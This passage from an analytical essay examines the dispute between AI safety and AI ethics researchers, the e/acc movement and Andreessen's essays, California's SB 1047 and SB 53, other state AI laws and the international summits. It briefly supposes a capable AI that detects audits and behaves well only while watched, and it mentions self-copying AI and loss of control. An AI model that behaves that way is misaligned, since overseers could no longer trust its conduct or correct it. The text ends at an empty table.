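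On this view, the ethics camp's remedies do not scale to more capable systems. Ethics researchers audit systems for bias, document their training data and try to make companies liable for harm. These remedies suit a program that sorts job applications, because the program can't distinguish an audit from ordinary use and its owner can withdraw it after the first complaints. A much more capable system might detect the audit and behave well until it ended, and liability would be useless after a disaster that nobody survived. Swoboda and colleagues give the more modest example of removing biased and toxic text from training data, which makes sense for present harms but would achieve nothing on some accounts of existential risk.

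Roytburg and Miller describe another complaint, which they call the "scoping argument". The complaint is that calls for justice or inclusivity may be right but don't specify what an engineer should change in a model. This objection would be fair even if AI never became more capable than it is today.

The claim about scaling is convincing for bias tests and data cleaning, but less so for the ethics camp's programme as a whole. A rule that outsiders must audit a system before its release would also bind the maker of a very powerful system, and many safety researchers support such a rule. Building only systems with defined tasks, as Gebru and Torres prefer, would avoid superintelligence altogether if that limit could be enforced. The safety camp has a scaling problem too, since nobody has yet shown how to control a system more capable than its makers.

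Critics in the AI ethics camp often dismissed large language models as "spicy autocorrect". In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used such a model to read and classify more than 3,500 research papers for a study of the dispute between safety and ethics researchers. That doesn't show that AI will escape human control, but it weakens the dismissal and makes it harder to argue that warnings about losing control depend on exaggerating what the systems can do.

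### Who counts as an expert

All three of Gieryn's goals appear in this dispute. Safety researchers sought to expand their authority when they moved from technical papers to open letters and government summits, entering policy work that ethics researchers had been doing for years. Ethics researchers who reply that extinction research isn't science are trying to keep that authority for themselves, as the Edinburgh anatomists did against the phrenologists. Safety researchers inside AI companies protect their autonomy when they blame the danger on a race that no single company can stop. Ethics researchers reject this excuse because it takes responsibility away from the people building AI.

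Even the words for the two camps draw boundaries between their concerns. Bristow and colleagues note that if "safety" refers only to extinction, then a biased police algorithm is not a safety problem, even for people arrested because of it. Calling bias a "near-term" issue suggests that those who study it are short-sighted, although few people expect discrimination to end soon. "Ethics" is also misleading, because the belief that we have a duty to future generations is an ethical view too.

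The charges that the camps make against each other are surprisingly similar.

| Charge | Against safety researchers | Against ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative | They put numbers on catastrophes without evidence | They assume without argument that people will stay in control |
| Unscientific | They treat software as if it were a person | They make demands that no engineer can test |
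| Parochial | They are mostly well-off white men who claim to speak for humanity | They have "pet issues" that are minor next to extinction |
| Political | They serve an ideology, and the companies too | They are one-sided and argue about status |

To examine the charge that research on existential risk is speculative, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers from two large databases of academic journals. They found many bold claims with little support. Several papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to observe, and one author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few of the papers discussed the infrastructure and institutions that such a system would depend on.

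That is a fair criticism of those papers. But safety researchers publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, which Bareis and colleagues left out, so the review probably missed much of what these researchers consider their best work. Bareis and colleagues also claim that Marc Andreessen's political ties helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen condemns "existential risk" too in his manifesto.

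Outsiders like Andreessen see the two camps as being on the same side. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), a letter from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, complained that "AI doomers" had done better than "AI optimists" at framing the story of AI's progress. Gebru also opposed the pause letter, but that division can only place her among the pessimists. An ethics researcher may object to deploying a system and a safety researcher to training it, but a person who wants to sell the system hears both objections as opposition to progress.

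Safety and ethics researchers make it easier for others to dismiss both sets of concerns when they deny each other's expertise. People who want to do nothing about these risks can quote an ethics researcher who calls extinction a fantasy or a safety researcher who calls bias minor. Nick Clegg did something similar when he ran global affairs at Meta, saying that current problems deserved full attention and expressing scepticism about speculative, futuristic predictions. He may well have meant it, but the argument had come from people who were also among Meta's harshest critics.

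### How separate the two camps are

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the culture of the safety camp in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They looked at its online forums and career advice, its forecasting, its safety research, and its prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads its books, chooses a career on its advice, and goes to work for an AI company, but still reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings.

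Someone on that path could meet the same ideas for years without hearing a serious objection, which fits the ethics camp's charge of insularity. But the study covered only the safety camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that comparable research on the ethics camp is largely missing, so it may be just as insular.

Roytburg and Miller studied which AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. To map collaboration, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

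Of the collaborations counted, 83.1% were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would be roughly half. Safety authors found 73.5% of their collaborators in their own field, and ethics authors 68.2%. Specialists do mostly collaborate within their own field, but the three percentages are consistent only if every author belongs to one of two groups. In fact, 51% of the authors had published work containing terms from both fields, so the calculation must have either left them out or assigned them to a side.

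Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how academics collaborate in general, with a few people connected to many others. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

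Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI safety and AI ethics papers say about each other's field. They took 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it dealt with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Each paper was then placed in one of four groups based on its two scores.

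| How papers treat the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence: both fields' concerns appear, with little debate | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging: debate and a joint approach | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation: rejection of the other field's approach | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, but only 32 papers in total did so. The dispute is much more prominent in open letters and on social media than in research. Most researchers write about something else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from having no particular reason to raise the subject, as when a paper about explaining loan decisions doesn't mention extinction.

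The scores are somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their agreement with the model was only moderate at first. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research, so the study may have missed some of the best examples of bridging.

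Although the two fields rarely engage with each other, they share several problems. Both work on explaining what a model is doing, checking whether tests measure what they are meant to, and addressing weak regulation. They overlap most directly on alignment with human values. About a third of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, and some use a safety method to answer an ethics question, such as whose values a system should follow. In confrontational papers, researchers ask whether anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target at all. This is a problem even by the safety camp's own standards, because a perfectly obedient system must still follow some particular person's or group's instructions.

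Technical work rarely bridges the two fields. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with protecting models against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. This leaves some practical problems that neither field takes responsibility for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research that found that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team could introduce such a method, and an ethics team could discover the harm only later.

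Researchers who meet in person seem to disagree less than their camps' reputations suggest. *Studying People to Study AI* includes a survey of 93 researchers, in which technical, social and governance researchers gave similar ratings of how serious four risks were, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines. Many participants came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so they were probably friendlier than average. Even there, one said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempt to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year".

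### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument is the ethics camp's most influential charge. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* (2023), the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, said that focusing on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In an essay the same year, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about what deserves it, so one frightening subject can crowd out others.

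Swoboda and colleagues stated the argument as explicit premises. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, moves those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the premises. ChatGPT explains the boom in investment better than warnings do, and executives were influential long before anyone feared extinction from AI. Politicians have continued to pass laws about present problems, such as the deepfake bills that California's governor signed in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so it matters that readers can check their evidence.

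Much of that evidence comes from Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety camp. In late 2023, he examined how attention to AI's present harms had changed since extinction risk became major news that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Prominent ethics researchers had gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and their organisations were still receiving grants.

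Grunewald also compared Google searches, using a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald called this weak evidence, because events not included in the model could have affected several searches at once.

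The best evidence for the distraction argument in Grunewald's review is Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and the other covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. That may have been true, but it could also have been an excuse for giving those harms less time.

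Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risk but no less worried about present harms, which participants considered the more serious concern throughout.

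The experiments are good evidence against the simple argument that frightening people about one danger makes them forget another. But worry isn't scarce in the way that time and money are. A survey respondent can be very concerned about both bias and extinction, while a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose which to discuss. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage.

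Grunewald's data cover real events, but they can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in nearly everything to do with AI grew in 2023, and interest in bias might otherwise have grown faster. Neither project measured how officials divide their time, which research students choose, or what a regulator drops when it takes on a new subject, which is where a distraction would do the most damage. The distraction argument looks wrong as a general claim about public attention, but it may sometimes be right about a particular summit or budget, and each case would have to be checked.

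Grunewald concluded that the two camps should argue about how likely and how serious the risks are. Work on extinction is a distraction if the risk is a fantasy, but not if extinction is a real possibility within a few decades. Someone who says only that a concern is distracting hasn't addressed how likely or serious it is. The same is true of a safety researcher who calls bias a distraction from extinction.

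### Attempts to cross the line

Some safety and ethics researchers have signed statements together. In June 2023, FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, published a statement on AI harms and policy. Its signatories included Gebru, Algorithmic Justice League founder Joy Buolamwini, MIT alignment researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell and former White House adviser Alondra Nelson. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* (2023), Nelson cited a working group which held that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention.

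The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, used a similar method on a larger scale. The signatories asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The suggested limits included bans on mass surveillance, which the ethics camp has opposed for years, and on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, a classic fear of the safety camp. Listing both together lets people agree on rules without agreeing on which danger matters more, but it doesn't help them choose when a government will adopt only one.

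Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, tried to answer the safety camp's arguments directly. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compared AI with electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories and offices were slow to reorganise around it. They expected people to have time to adapt to AI as well, and preferred to make society more resilient rather than restrict who can build powerful models. They took accidents, misuse and inequality seriously, and gave reasons for doubting that AI would escape human control.

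The word "normal" also draws a boundary, because it makes people who expect something stranger sound unreasonable. But Narayanan and Kapoor had made claims about the speed of change that others could dispute, and the people they disagreed with most engaged with those claims. In November 2025 they published a list of shared views with the "AI 2027" team, whose scenario describes AI advancing extremely fast and says it may wipe out humanity. Both sides agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that alignment remained unsolved, and that AI companies should be more transparent. They also agreed that a truly general AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether it would arrive soon, which events can settle.

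A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) with Rishi Bommasani. They now expected rapid improvement to continue and took seriously the idea that AI might automate AI research, though they didn't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still thought people and organisations would determine how quickly AI changed society, and they wanted those institutions reformed. Ethics researchers have asked for much the same for years. A safety researcher could accept nearly all of this and still object that institutions reform slowly while the systems they are supposed to govern improve every few months.

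## "Doomers", "decels" and the fight over state AI laws

In May 2022, ten months before the pause letter, a few friends on Twitter started a movement to speed up AI. They called it effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a play on effective altruism. In a post that Know Your Meme reproduces, one founder announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". The next day another founder, who posted as Beff Jezos, described e/acc as what happens when engineers have had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers.

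By November 2023 the movement could fill a San Francisco nightclub, under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". Roose writes in *The Automation Race* that its members had bonded over "shared scorn" for people they called decels and doomers. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, ran the Beff Jezos account. He said his friends in technology got depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", so he wanted an ideology in which engineers were heroes. The insults began partly as a way to cheer people up, which fits the strain theory of ideology that Gieryn drew on.

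"Doomer" was in use before the accelerationists adopted it. In the 2000s, people who expected oil to run out and society to collapse were using the word on internet forums, some of them to describe themselves. By 2019 it was a familiar word for people who had given up hope about the climate. "Decel" is a different accusation, and many people fit only one of the two descriptions. An engineer who thinks AI may kill everyone but helps build it anyway is a doomer and not a decel, while a campaigner against facial recognition may be a decel with no opinion about extinction.

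"Doomer" soon spread to writers who had no sympathy with e/acc. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Prospect explained this to British readers as a dispute between doomers and accelerationists, and criticised both. In *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*, Helfrich wanted regulators to deal with present harms and complained that the British government seemed "in the thrall of the doomers". Both writers used the label, though neither accepted that AI needed less regulation.

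The movement's theory combines physics and economics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon wrote as "beff" in July 2022, starts from the hypothesis that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up, which would explain why life and intelligence arose. On this view, markets continue the process by moving resources to whoever finds a use for them. Verdon argues that regulators cannot steer such a system because their models of it are too simple, and that when they suppress variety, they also suppress the experiments that would improve the system. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and let technology develop freely.

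Even if the universe favours an outcome, it doesn't follow that people should pursue it. A reader illustrated this in a reply to the notes with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish younger living things. The point about regulators is much stronger, and free-market economists have made it for decades. But variety is useful only if failed experiments stay small enough for others to learn from them, and the safety camp's main worry is that one failure might be too large for that.

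### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen turned this attitude into an argument politicians could use. In June 2023, he published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, which invests in AI companies. He told Fortune (2023) that he had felt obliged to intervene because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and was producing demands for regulation.

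Andreessen argues in the essay that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to income, so adding machine intelligence to human intelligence is a moral obligation. He says that every important technology has set off a moral panic. He admits that a panic may contain a legitimate concern, but thinks the panic inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

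He discusses five fears and rejects four of them: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take people's jobs, or make inequality much worse. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and proposes using existing criminal law and defensive AI to deal with it. He thinks the greatest danger is that China wins the race to develop AI.

Andreessen calls the fear of extinction a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, and no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. This misses the safety camp's argument, which does not depend on AI being alive or having wants in the human sense. A chess program can play to checkmate its opponent without feeling anything about the game. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what evidence would refute the fear and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone, which are fair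 questions for any safety researcher who wants a law.

He uses "doomer" very broadly. People worried about hate speech are a "kind of doomer", people who expect machines to cause mass unemployment are "automation-kills-jobs doomers", and professional AI safety experts and AI ethicists are "paid to be doomers". He also calls the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult. Oddly, he spends a long time on people's motives after saying earlier in the essay that impugning them isn't enough.

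### Whether delay costs lives

Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that undeveloped AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also named deceleration as an enemy and wrote that markets and technology had driven growth for hundreds of years "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites".

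The claim about lives is partly right, since a cure that arrives a year later is too late for some patients. Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine, and by raising the lives that AI could end. The first question doesn't fully answer the claim, because Amodei expects the same general-purpose models that worry people to do much of the work of finding cures, so slowing them would probably slow some medicine too.

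The second question does much more damage, because Andreessen counts deaths on only one side. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Suppose, absurdly, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives. It would still save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

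60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

or three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the figure falls to 0.075 of a point, and counting people not yet born would lower it again.

None of this shows that a delay would reduce the risk. If only careful companies observe a pause, it could lead to deaths without making AI any safer. Anyone who puts the risk near zero, as Andreessen does, should oppose any delay, but someone who puts it at 5 or 10% should ask how much of that risk a particular delay would remove. Calling the delay murder would also make a murderer of an investor who backs a cryptocurrency instead of cancer research, and it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk or how much a delay would reduce it.

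Critics expected to be called "decels" whatever they said. A writer at 404 Media, who professed to be a big fan of technology, said the opponents Andreessen described were a strawman and expected that label for saying so. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune (2023), thought that treating so much of society with "withering contempt" would turn people against growth. He therefore considered this kind of futurism "decelerationist in practice".

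### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrowed his account of regulation from the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains that Baptists supported limits on alcohol sales for religious reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they made money from illegal alcohol. The theory is that regulation tends to last when a moral group and a commercial group both want it.

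In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear disaster, while the bootleggers are executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and free, openly available models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the 2010 American banking reform, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left them much bigger.

This is a serious argument because it holds even if the Baptists are right about the danger. There was also some evidence for it. In May 2023 Altman had suggested to US senators that the government license the most powerful models, and a rich company can get a licence much more easily than a new one can. But Andreessen applies the theory to only one side. Investors in AI companies profit when governments leave those companies alone, and sincere believers in progress can give them moral cover just as Baptists can for bootleggers.

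If the theory is right, the biggest AI companies should welcome safety rules that their smaller rivals would struggle to meet. That prediction was tested in California the following year.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by further training a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described such models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

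Before training a model covered by SB 1047, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for "critical harm". The term meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI acting with little supervision in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them. Harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Andreessen had asked how anyone would recognise the danger zone, and each company would have had to publish its answer in its safety protocol, with trade secrets removed.

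The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required the owners of large computing clusters to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

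The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Hinton, Russell and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported it. The supporters used the language of the safety camp. The Assembly committee began its analysis with a letter from AI company employees that mentions human extinction, and called the bill a "strong framework" against that danger. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) pointed out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had defined safety to include protection from discrimination. A model could meet that definition and fail one based on extinction risk, or the reverse.

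The large companies' positions on SB 1047 are weak support for the theory that they acted as "bootleggers", backing regulation to shut out smaller competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. After amendments it had sought, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, supported it. Only two of these five companies leaned towards the bill, and it did not apply to start-ups that spent less than $100 million on a model.

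### Objections with and without a label

Some opponents of the bill attacked the people who were worried about AI risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "delusional think-tanks" were promoting an illusion of existential risk. Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, criticized the forecast more than anyone's character when he said the bill created liability for "science-fiction risks". Most of the formal opposition was more polite and more specific.

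| Objection | What it concerns | What the bill's text offers in reply |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is an illusion or science fiction | The forecast, or the people making it | Tests for a few defined harms |
| Size is a poor measure of danger | Threshold | The state could change the computing figure from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum |
| Nobody can promise that a model is safe | Liability | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" during the summer |
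| Developers can't control models they have given away | Open models | No duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control |
| National security is a federal matter | Jurisdiction | None |

Four of these five objections would make sense even to someone who fully expected AI to be dangerous. Wiener evidently thought so too, because he kept amending the bill to meet them. Besides the change to "reasonable care", he dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division and added the $10 million minimum for further training. He also removed a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, after opponents warned founders that they could go to prison.

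The objection about open models was the hardest to meet. The Assembly committee told open-source developers that they could "rest easy", since the models they downloaded would contain no "kill switch". That was true for people who download models, but a company that publishes one would have had to assess what others might do by modifying it, and to take reasonable care that it did not help cause a disaster. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A cautious lawyer might well have advised the company not to publish. Whether that is a defect in the bill depends on how dangerous the model is, not on anyone's attitude to progress.

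Wiener insisted that the bill would not "in any way impede innovation" and called it "reasonable, light-touch" (Fortune, 2024). The "doomer" label did not stop the legislature from passing the bill by large margins. The Senate passed an earlier version 32 to 1, and the Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he called it "well-intentioned" and used no label for its supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve.

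His first reason was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a good criticism of the fixed $100 million minimum, since better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of ability. But the obvious remedy is to cover more models, and the bill's opponents would have objected to that even more.

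Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions" without considering whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive. Regulating by setting and data suits software that screens job applicants, but it suits the harms in SB 1047 much less well, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only an ordinary chat window.

He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. Twelve days earlier, at a conference in San Francisco, he had spoken of a possible "chilling effect" on open-source developers. That concern does not appear in the message.

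The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Governor Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation", though it also called efforts to promote AI safety "critical". In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI around the world.

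### The laws that passed

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026.

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties of developers | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Test models, be able to shut them down, withhold any that pose an unreasonable risk | From 2026 |
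| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | In force from January 2027 | Similar to the California and New York laws | From 2028 |

The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was the move from controlling models to making companies disclose how they handle them. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, and stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to keep that ability. The committee also wanted to exempt companies with annual revenue under $100 million, but the final law set the threshold for its main duties at $500 million. The law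 protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million, but does not require companies to withhold dangerous models.

New York moved in the same direction. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to SB 53 and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

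Illinois then adopted one of the measures California had given up, independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require them every year for large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

The coalition had changed too. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency under the motto "trust but verify", and Wiener based SB 53 on it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. Several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue.

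The framing changed too. SB 1047's title referred to "Safe and Secure Innovation", while SB 53 became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53's sponsors could present it as a way to make companies keep their word, which appeals to people who have never thought about extinction. The law still covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

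SB 53 also weakens Newsom's explanation of his veto of SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models it covers, and it takes no more account of where a model is used than SB 1047 did. Any objection to those features in 2024 should have applied equally to SB 53 in 2025. SB 53 dropped the duties to withhold and shut down models, and most of the liability that came with them.

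### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's AI law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, is a useful comparison because it came from the ethics camp's concerns and had nothing to do with extinction. It covered AI that plays a large part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters, and required makers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using them would have to assess their effects, tell people about them and offer a way to appeal.

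This law regulated AI according to its use, which Newsom would soon criticise SB 1047 for not doing, but it still faced the charge of being anti-innovation. Polis signed it "with reservations", worried about its effect on the state's technology industry, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. He also objected that it covered discriminatory results regardless of intent. In March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a similar bill, arguing that it would harm jobs, investment and innovation.

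Colorado's law was supposed to start in February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on changes and postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the required assessments. It keeps notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions, and a chance to have a person review those decisions.

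This could have happened without anyone calling the supporters doomers. The original law would have imposed paperwork on banks, hospitals, employers and software firms across the state, and they complained about it. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very rich companies. A law that burdens thousands of businesses will always have more opponents than one that burdens a few, whichever danger it addresses.

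### Label or content

The content of the bills explains these outcomes much better than the labels do. Opponents of regulation used "doomer" at least as often in 2025 and 2026 as they had in 2024. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy". Federal officials were trying to override state laws, and an industry-funded campaign soon targeted the New York bill's sponsor. States still passed safety laws once the bills required much less. Colorado is further evidence, because its legislators cut back a law whose supporters didn't fit the label.

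Four bills and a discrimination law are a small sample, and other things changed between 2024 and 2026. AI became more capable, and more voters worried about it. Newsom, who was widely expected to run for president, also had reasons to please both Silicon Valley and its critics. Lobbying by large employers may have mattered more than any argument.

Labels could still have influenced what the sponsors dared to propose. Wiener was calling SB 1047 "light-touch" before it reached the governor, and a politician who expects to be called "anti-innovation" has a reason to write a weaker bill. But SB 53 dropped the provisions that companies had attacked over cost and liability and kept those on catastrophic risk, which opponents had mocked as science fiction. If ridicule had driven the changes, the catastrophic risk provisions should have been cut first.

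## How governments renamed and redirected AI safety work

While American states were passing AI safety laws, national governments were dropping the word "safety". Britain and the United States both removed it from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. The international AI summits also replaced "safety" in their name, first with "action" and then with "impact". A new name can come with a large change in the work or none at all, so it has to be compared with the institutes' government instructions, funding and subsequent publications.

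### From safety to action to impact

The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, brought together the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "issues of control". It also affirmed that fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights needed attention. This included the AI ethics camp's concerns, but the governments set an agenda only for the most advanced models and mostly welcomed existing work elsewhere on the other problems.

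France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. The final statement, which had 60 signatories (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), covers access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and human rights. It mentions safety briefly, mostly to praise the earlier summits, and leaves out catastrophe and loss of control. This was a much better result for the ethics camp than for the safety camp.

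China signed the statement at the Paris AI summit, but the United States and Britain did not, according to PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*. The two countries had different reasons. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security, so Britain refused partly because the text contained too little about danger.

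India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's nonbinding declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The text reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "fairness" or "human rights", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its closest thing to a warning is a short passage on the importance of "security in AI systems".

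| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
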